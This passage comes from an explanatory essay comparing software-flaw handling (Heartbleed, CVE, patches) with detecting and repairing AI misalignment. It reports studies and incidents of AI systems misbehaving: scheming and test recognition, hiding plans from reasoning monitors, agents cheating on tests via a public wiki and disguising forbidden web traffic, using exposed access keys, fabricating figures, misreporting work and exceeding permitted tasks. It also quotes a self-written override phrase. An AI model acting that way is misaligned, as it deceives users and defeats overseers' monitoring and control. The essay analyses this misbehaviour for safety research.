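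The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent, and by o4-mini from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent. These figures roughly match the thirtyfold reduction reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a summary of the study. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Apollo and OpenAI therefore edited the reasoning to describe the situation as either a test or real, then let the model continue. The models took fewer covert actions when the edited reasoning described a test than when it described a real situation. Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that part of the reduction came from the models becoming better at recognising tests.

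Suppose a model misbehaves 4 percent of the time when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises half the tests, the developer measures a rate of 2 percent. If a later version recognises 95 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2 percent, which looks like a tenfold improvement even if the model behaves exactly as before in real use. Actual models are less consistent, but OpenAI acknowledges that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment results.

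Evaluation awareness makes misalignment harder to detect than security flaws, but not unobservable. Apollo and OpenAI found the effect by experiment, and developers can make tests more realistic or build them from real conversations. A good test result is still weaker evidence for a model than for a web server, especially when the model can do things in the real world that it rarely does in tests.

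### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

Researchers can also test how well hidden misalignment can be found by hiding some deliberately. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment in which they gave a model an unwanted objective and asked four teams to work out what it was within three days.

The objective concerned the scoring models used in post-training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents claiming that these scoring models had 52 odd preferences. One was for chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of these supposed preferences. It learned to exploit the others as well, which suggested that it had picked up the general aim of getting high scores, not just particular tricks. Finally, they trained it to deny having this aim when asked.

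Three of the four teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into patterns people can often interpret. The fourth team could only chat with the model, as a customer can, and did not find the objective.

This result is more encouraging for developers, who always have the weights and the data, than for outside auditors, who often have neither. Outsiders sometimes have partial access. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), the two companies tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off but could not read the models' private reasoning. Four teams are also a small sample, and they knew that there was something to find.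 The training data contained documents that described it, and a developer looking for an accidental aim would have no such documents to search for.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat a search many times. In July 2025 an agent from Anthropic examined the same model and found the root cause in 13 percent of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

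*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and excessive deference to users. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. The investigating agent did best with tools that only converse with the model, especially those that use other models to generate a wide range of prompts. Tools for examining the internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own were of little benefit to the agent. This is surprising after the 2025 result, and may mean that the three successful teams owed their success more to the training data than to the weights.

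In *AuditBench*, the way a model was trained also strongly affected how easy its planted behaviour was to find. The behaviour was easier to find when models had learned it from documents than when they had learned it by imitating examples, and more thorough training against confessing made it harder to find. An accidental aim might be easier to find than a planted one, since nobody trained the model to conceal it, or harder, since it might not fit any description an investigator would think to try. Tests with planted objectives cannot show which is more likely.

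### Reading the model's reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the first one's reasoning as it works and raises an alarm if it finds an unwanted plan. Malware analysts have no equivalent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a reasoning model that could cheat at programming tasks. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, but it caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and only 60 percent when it could see just the actions. A sentence about making the tests pass without fixing the program is much easier to spot than the same trick in a thousand lines of code.

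The method relies on developers not training the model on what its reasoning says. If training rewards only the result, the model gains nothing by leaving a bad plan out of its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, and with enough of this training the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning in training, and that it hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from customers mainly to keep it free of that supervision over the long term.

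Researchers from several competing developers agreed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's chain of thought was promising but would miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI has since tried to measure how well this works, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes several kinds of test. In one kind, experimenters change a task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They then ask a monitor to tell from the reasoning alone whether the hint had an effect. If the hint changed the answer but the monitor cannot tell, the reasoning has left out something important.

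By September 2026 Pachocki was warning that OpenAI could rely on the method less and less, although he still calls it the company's main bet for checking how its models behave in new situations. He gives three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
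2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Improved pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write out no reasoning at all.

The last two remove much of what made the method work. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, had explained why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025). Models of the usual design had to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and they were bad at leaving things out of it even when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented this weakness as good news. A model that can reason more without writing it out, and has more control over what it writes, has more opportunities to do something that a monitor will miss.

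*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. Pachocki calls Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Both statements can be true, but a developer who can see less of a model's reasoning should be less certain that its aims have improved, and OpenAI is judging its own product. Pachocki thinks it may be possible to overcome the difficulties, for instance by training monitors that can also see a network's internal activity.

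With reasoning models, one of developers' best tools has become less effective as the models have improved. Security has no real parallel to this loss. A bug in a C program does not get harder to read when the processor gets faster, and the tools for finding bugs have mostly improved over the years.

### What developers can do with a suspect model

AI developers looking for misalignment have some advantages over people looking for software flaws, and even more over anyone checking whether an employee is honest. They can repeat a situation a thousand times, changing one word each time, and compare how the model responds. They can also alter the model's reasoning, as Apollo and OpenAI did, and see what it does next.

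Researchers can also change a model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output mentioned that it might be being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit. Anthropic's researchers then found internal patterns connected with recognising tests and suppressed them. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, which suggested that its good results had depended partly on recognising tests. Suppressing these patterns is rather like removing the test-detection code from malware, although researchers cannot be sure that they have found all the relevant patterns.

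Looking at real use is the equivalent of measuring a diesel car's emissions on the road. Sheahan describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Closely reading millions of conversations is too much work for people, so OpenAI used reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, check whether the assistant had caused it, and group the problems to reveal common patterns.

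Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, which makes mood a useful clue but far from proof. If 1 percent of other conversations contained a violation, about 2 percent of those with a worsening mood would, and the judges would still have to reject the remaining 98 percent. On a separate set of cases labelled by human experts, newer judges were better both at finding real problems without false alarms and at estimating their severity, with GPT-5 beating o3 and o3 beating o1. The judges also detected known differences between models without being told what to look for, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o, which had drawn complaints.

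The assistant's mistake became clear only when the user who had lost whole rows of a spreadsheet complained. The judges also found some problems that users did not seem to notice, but this method starts its search with unhappy users. It may therefore miss an assistant that flatters people into bad decisions, because those people may be content. The method is also of little use for an agent that works alone for days, because there may be no user in the conversation to get annoyed.

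### The agents on DseWiki

In 2026 many of OpenAI's agents posted on DseWiki, a German-language programming website that anyone can edit, although OpenAI had not intended them to. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents made about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They first managed to post on 24 May and stopped on 22 June. Other accounts give a longer period, about six weeks in TechSpot and roughly two months in Nolan.

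The agents were taking timed tests that required them to look things up on the web, and they used the wiki to help each other cheat. They passed answers and links from one group of agents to the next. Some tried to work out the random numbers behind the questions so they could predict what would come up. Others described ways around their Internet restrictions, including one that made forbidden requests look like traffic to an approved address. The agents also kept "heartbeat" pages, unrelated to Heartbleed, which helped them tell when their sessions were about to end.

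A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. On 21 June someone visited the site from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would, and the posts stopped the next day. Outside researchers who later studied the case inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and shut it down.

Those researchers, the Nightingale Collective, discovered the posts in late August. According to SiliconANGLE, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen used the wiki's edit history to reconstruct what the moderator had deleted. The group published its report on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, eleven weeks after the visit from its network.

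OpenAI explained that it had usually treated misalignment as a research question and described it in research publications, and that the wiki posts had looked like more of the misalignment it had already written about. It had handled the July intrusion into Hugging Face as a security breach and disclosed it much sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats this distinction as a real one. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to people, property or the environment. A little-used wiki full of posts by AI agents fits neither category well, and these reports go to regulators, not the public. Nolan reports that the European Commission later confirmed it had received a report about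 the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

The case is partly reassuring evidence about hidden misalignment. The agents wrote down what they were doing on a public website, and a volunteer moderator spotted it within weeks. They were not concealing a deep aim that would have taken years of neuroscience to discover. But tens of days and thousands of posts passed before anyone stopped them, and the tests they were cheating on presumably kept producing scores. The main obstacle to the public finding out was that the people who knew about the incident did not talk about it.

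Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found several sites besides DseWiki where agents had apparently taken unauthorised actions. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this is unconfirmed. The volunteers can read the posts but usually cannot tell which company was running the agents, whereas OpenAI could compare the posts with its own records.

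### Misalignment reports and vulnerability registers

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of earlier incidents. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve, but it has set no deadline for complex ones. Each published report must cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the problem and what it will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

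The first six reports contain the sort of detail that was missing in June. During long tasks, a model writes summaries of its progress so that it can continue later. One unreleased model added instructions to these summaries to ignore its normal limits, and OpenAI found 27 such cases. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* quotes one that began, "You are freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." Another model, asked for a company's earnings, searched for access keys others had left exposed and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. A third model ran a program to work out an answer about the sizes of lakes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to the Internet and cited that.

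OpenAI cautions that these individual cases do not show how common such behaviour is and are not a full account of what it knows. The earliest case dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

Software security has had a public register since 1999. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each known flaw a number, and Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160. Anyone who finds a flaw can ask for a number, and several hundred organisations around the world can assign one. The numbers let a hospital's technicians, a journalist and the seller of a security scanner know that they are all talking about the same flaw, and the entries usually list the affected versions. The two systems compare as follows:

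| | CVE | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A flaw in particular versions of a product | An incident, sometimes in a model nobody outside can use |
| Who can report | Anyone | OpenAI's employees |
| Who decides to publish | One of many organisations, some independent of the maker | OpenAI |
| Deadline | None, though many researchers give the maker about 90 days | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases |
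| Can outsiders check it? | Usually, if they can get the software | Rarely |

CVE has gaps too, because a company that discovers a flaw in its own product can fix it quietly without asking for a number. Flaws are also normally kept secret during repair, because a public description helps attackers. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, its policy is to tell the maker privately and avoid public trackers by default. This reason for secrecy applies less to misalignment. If a model tends to invent earnings figures, its users are safer if they know, and there is usually no attacker to exploit the information. Reports on how agents get around monitoring are an exception, since other models may learn from them.

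Without a shared register, people also struggle to count incidents. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. It has two entries for the wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) in spring 2024. AI wrote both summaries, and both dates are wrong. Giving each incident a single number and naming a person responsible for its entry would prevent most of these duplicates and errors.

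*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices that designers of a better system would have to make, starting with what the system is for. CVE exists mainly so that users can protect themselves, usually by installing an update. A report on an unreleased model gives users nothing to install, but it can help other developers look for the same behaviour and help governments judge how well companies control their models. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and the company is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

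The framework is currently voluntary, and it might not have revealed the wiki incident much sooner. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes the slowest track as meant for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. DseWiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI could have put the incident on this track, the only one without a deadline.

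## How a known flaw is repaired in software and in a trained model

To repair a known flaw, developers have to change the software or the model and check that the change does no new damage. For most software, this is easier than getting the repair onto every machine. AI developers, by contrast, can often give all their users a changed model within a day, but they have much less control than software developers do over what the change does.

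### The patch for Heartbleed

Heartbleed made web servers return whatever was next to a short message in memory. Once researchers had reported it, OpenSSL's programmers knew which few procedures to look at, because only a small part of the program answered these messages. The central change, slightly simplified, was two lines:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > record_length)
    return 0;
```

A message contains one byte for its type, two bytes for the stated length of its text (`payload`), the text itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. If someone sends one letter but claims to have sent 65,000, the message is 20 bytes long, while a message with that stated length should be at least 65,019. The server now discards any message that is shorter than its stated length requires.

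The repair is easy to test. A programmer sends a false message and gets no answer, then sends some accurate ones and gets the same answers as before. Anyone who reads the two lines of code can also see that an accurate message always passes the check.

The first patch for Shellshock was incomplete, and Bash's maintainers needed several more within days. Patches can also break things that used to work, but programmers can usually find the lines responsible and remove them.

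OpenSSL published the corrected version on 7 April 2014, the day the public learned of the flaw. Robert Graham, a security researcher, scanned the Internet and counted about 600,000 vulnerable servers at first, about 318,000 a month later and about 309,000 after two months. Almost everyone who was going to update had done so in the first month. Many of the remaining machines were probably devices that nobody maintained.

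### Six ways to change what a model does

Suppose a developer has confirmed that its model, working as a company's email assistant, gives larger refunds to customers who flatter it. The developer has six main options. The times in the table are rough estimates for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

| Repair | What it changes | Time to reach users | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
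| Roll back | Which version people use | About a day | The training method that produced the bad version |
| Change the system prompt | The written instructions ahead of each conversation | Hours | The weights, and so the habit itself |
| Add a filter | Which requests and answers get through | Days or weeks | The weights, and anything the filter fails to recognise |
| Fine-tune | The weights, using a fairly small set of examples or rewards | Days or weeks | Behaviour in situations unlike the examples |
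| Retrain | All the weights, from pretraining onwards | Months | The cause, if it is in the recipe and nobody has found it |
| Withhold | Who can use the model | At once | The model |

When a developer repairs a hosted model, the repair is made for everyone, and users don't have to install it. Web services have the same advantage, but the makers of phones, routers and hospital equipment mostly do not. However, companies that build on a hosted model can often choose a dated version that stays the same, which protects them from unexpected changes but also delays repairs. People who run open weights decide for themselves whether to install a repair.

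*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix closer to an ordinary patch, for customers with their own copies of a model. The patch consists of 50 artificial tokens that go in front of every input. For one version of Llama 2, each token is a row of 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 numbers, about 0.003 percent of the model's size. Training adjusts only these numbers. The patched model first learns to imitate a safer model's answers, then to prefer them to its own old answers.

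The patched models came close to the safer models on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, whereas a plain written instruction to be safe achieved little. The models tested were small and are now old. The method needs a safer model to copy, and it shares the weak point of software patches, since each customer has to install it.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April as a stopgap and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. On 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would probably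 get it that day, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The repair to ChatGPT was very fast for a product with about 500 million users. By comparison, half the servers exposed to Heartbleed were still vulnerable two months after the patch. The faulty ChatGPT update had reached users just as easily as the repair did.

The rollback removed the flattering version of the model but did not fix the training that produced it. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Another update trained the same way would probably have flattered users too, so OpenAI also had to change its training.

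A rollback also requires an earlier version without the flaw. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these models closely, noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, so OpenAI had a recent version to restore. A rollback can't fix prompt injection, because every earlier model is vulnerable to it too.

### What a proof about guardrails shows

Filters are popular because a developer can add one without changing the model. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, gives a proof about their limits. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev works, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails can be universally robust against prompts from adaptive attackers.

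The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin used in the 1970s to derive a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns a checker, meaning any fixed procedure that accepts only valid proofs, and runs roughly like this:

1. Pick a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden one with harmless words. So the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
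3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Apart from *n*, this program is always the same. If the fixed part takes 5,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 5,020.
4. If it ever output a prompt, a program of 5,020 bits would have produced something that provably needs more than a million. That is impossible, so the checker can never prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is often true.

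The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but the proof lacks a step needed to reach that conclusion. A filter that rejects everything is useless, but it lets no harmful prompt through. To support NIST's announcement, a theorem would have to show that no filter can stop every harmful prompt and still admit the harmless ones.

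Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, and the version of the proof that covers them is even weaker. The statement may be false for every one of the finitely many prompts, and this still counts as a success under the proof because no checker can prove a false statement.

Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. This advice does not depend on the theorem, and the experience of people who test filters is a better reason to follow it than Gödel's work. Vassilev also points out that the proof does not show attackers how to construct an attack.

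### Why a change to the weights spreads

The two new lines in OpenSSL run only when a particular kind of message arrives. In a language model, however, texts on quite different subjects share many weights, even if the model uses only a small fraction of them for each token. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of request can therefore change how it handles others.

The size of this side effect depends on how much two texts rely on the same weights. Suppose a developer takes one small training step on text *a*. If *L*<sub>a</sub> and *L*<sub>b</sub> are the model's losses on *a* and on some other text *b*, then the loss on *b* changes by about

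Δ*L*<sub>b</sub> ≈ −*η* ∇*L*<sub>a</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>b</sub>

where *η* is the size of the step and each gradient ∇*L* lists how strongly that loss responds to each weight. The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which is to say that their effects on the weights cancel out or do not overlap.

A toy model with two weights shows how training a model to fix one response can affect others. The model gives each request a score and refuses if the score is high. It adds the first weight to the score if the request is meant to do harm, and the second if the request contains the word "kill". Both weights start at 0. The developer trains the model to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?", and the training step adds 1 to both weights because both features are present. The score for that request rises from 0 to 2. The score for "How do I kill a frozen program?" also rises, from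 0 to 1, although the developer never trained the model on that question. The developer could add it as an example to answer, but would have to think of it first. A real model has billions of weights and doesn't come with a list of features.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage for small repairs in *PatchBench*. They collected 50 harmful requests that each of several open-weight models had answered, and tested four ways of making the model refuse. These methods adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights, so one might expect them to be more precise than fine-tuning. For each harmful request, Canesse and colleagues generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless requests that resembled it, five with a similar structure and five with the same alarming words.

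One method, CAST, raised the share of harmful requests and their variants that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 31.2 to 81.5 percent. But the share of similar harmless requests it answered fell from 97.1 to 70.8 percent. Its score on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who checked for side effects with MMLU alone would have seen almost none. On Gemma 3 4B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by half a point and the share of similar harmless requests answered by 22 points.

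Some repairs did much less damage to neighbouring requests. A method called AlphaSteer raised Qwen2.5 3B's refusal rate on the harmful requests from 40.1 to 92.5 percent, while the model's score on their neighbours fell by only 4.4 points. Its MMLU score also fell by nearly five points, though, so some of the damage was outside those neighbouring requests.

### Training on insecure code

Much larger side effects are possible. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80 percent of the time. Its answers to harmless questions about other things also began to include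 claims that AI should enslave humans, violent or illegal advice, and praise for Nazi ideology.

On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. One interpretation is that a malicious assistant would secretly give someone flawed code, and that training made the model more like such an assistant in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) stresses that the reason remains contested, and cites evidence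 that the result depends on the data, with insecure code leading to more control-seeking and incorrect advice leading to more harmful recommendations.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that such changes spread. After narrow training, models' internal activity had shifted in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions.

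The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also note that the rate was 6 percent, rather than 20 percent, on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. However, larger models were more susceptible.

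Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can mostly avoid emergent misalignment by stopping the training earlier. In five of the seven training runs that led to it, they found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90 percent of the task and was not yet measurably misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps, with 93 percent of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because the model they followed kept getting better at the task after misalignment began. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Stopping early probably helps, but the model ends up somewhat less skilled at the task. Also, "not measurably misaligned" means that a statistical test found no significant difference, and the test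 could easily miss a small one.

No developer would try to repair a model by training it on insecure code, but a company might do something similar by accident if it fine-tuned a model on its own old programs. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, other researchers have produced the same effect by training models to exploit flawed rewards, without any harmful content. Developers already have trouble avoiding flawed rewards.

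### Repairs that hide the problem

On ordinary tests, a little more training often seems to realign a model that narrow training has broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies. One mixes harmless data into the bad data, and another trains the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training to produce the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to do it only when asked.

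All three remedies reduced misalignment, but all three could leave some that appeared only when particular triggers were in the context. Models that looked repaired then gave the same kinds of misaligned answers as before, and the triggers were hard to predict. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the remedies still lowered the rate of misaligned answers when a trigger was present. It also cites a study of other unwanted behaviours in which inoculation prompting made two of six models more willing to do what it was supposed to prevent.

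Early stopping also had mixed results under hostile prompts. With training stopped early, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as a version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved like its fully trained, misaligned version.

Software patches can also be incomplete, as the Shellshock case shows. But once a programmer has seen that OpenSSL compares the two lengths, they know it will do so for every request. A developer who has fine-tuned a model has only test results and partial insight from tools for studying its internals to judge whether the fix will still hold when, for example, a user writes in Python.

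### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a combination of repairs to a model that OpenAI had paused after its existing tests missed several failures. The model was much more persistent than its predecessors. In one task, its instructions were to share its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's own rules were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code, and the model did so, getting past restrictions that had made earlier models give up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

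After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model further. Its models had been getting worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and training them to remember kept this one aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

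The training repair treated a cause of the flaw. Some of the model's apparent disregard for instructions seems to have been forgetting, which is much easier to fix than a bad goal. Forgetting cannot explain every case, since in another task the model wrote openly that it was working around a security check.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine. "Low severity" is a generous rating for the second case, because the command did no damage only because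 it timed out before it ran.

OpenAI restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks, which is decent evidence that the repairs helped. But the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it did not test how well the repairs work in new ones, and the company gave no figures.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

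Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains the trade-off. The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, which means stopping before a task is finished. But an agent that pushes harder through obstacles is also more likely to push through deliberate ones. Developers want it to find another way when a web page fails to load and to stop when it lacks permission, but these situations can look similar to an agent in the middle of a task. Two desirable repairs therefore interfered with each other, as the formula for training steps would suggest.

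Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public immediately but did not repair the flaw. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI intends to look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. That plan is reasonable if the flaw arose in post-training, but later versions will start with the flaw if it arose in pretraining.

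### Ten failures for automated researchers

Many repairs are slow because a researcher has to think of a method, train a model with it, and check the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced a few failures such as sycophancy and political bias. The new study covered ten failures, including deception, prompt injection, power seeking and reward hacking.

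For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open-weight model with two to seven billion weights. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip to train the model. The agents could read each other's results but were not allowed to use test data or copy answers from Claude or any larger model. A monitor checked their code for violations.

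Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any of them is zero. A repair that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, while one that closed 50 percent on all three would score 50. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

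Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. More importantly, on a benchmark that no agent had seen, the top method improved on the unrepaired model for all ten failures. The selected repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations run by the testing tool Petri. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a developer with a single test for a flaw will mostly teach the model to pass that test.

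The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures that people had worked on. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score, but none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

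In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had tuned its repair using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score.

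The check for side effects may also have missed some damage. The main experiments used three general tests. One was MMLU, and MMLU scores barely reflected the damage that Canesse and colleagues found among harmless neighbours. For the larger models, however, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests.

People already knew how to measure all ten failures. For a flaw with good tests, the study suggests that finding a repair may soon take little effort. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a less hopeful view of alignment research more broadly, because much of it is hard to check, and AIs doing the research could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice.

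A repair to a model may not last, because later training can change the weights that the repair depends on. By contrast, OpenSSL's length check stays in place when programmers rewrite other parts of the program. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

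## Irreversible harm and the room for trial and error

A developer can repair or replace a bad model only if the model's failure leaves somebody able to do so. Failures in computing have nearly always left people that chance. Many people who worry about AI expect that one day a failure will be irreversible, but that word can mean three different things:

- Damage that nobody can undo. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but it cannot bring back a patient who died while they were down.
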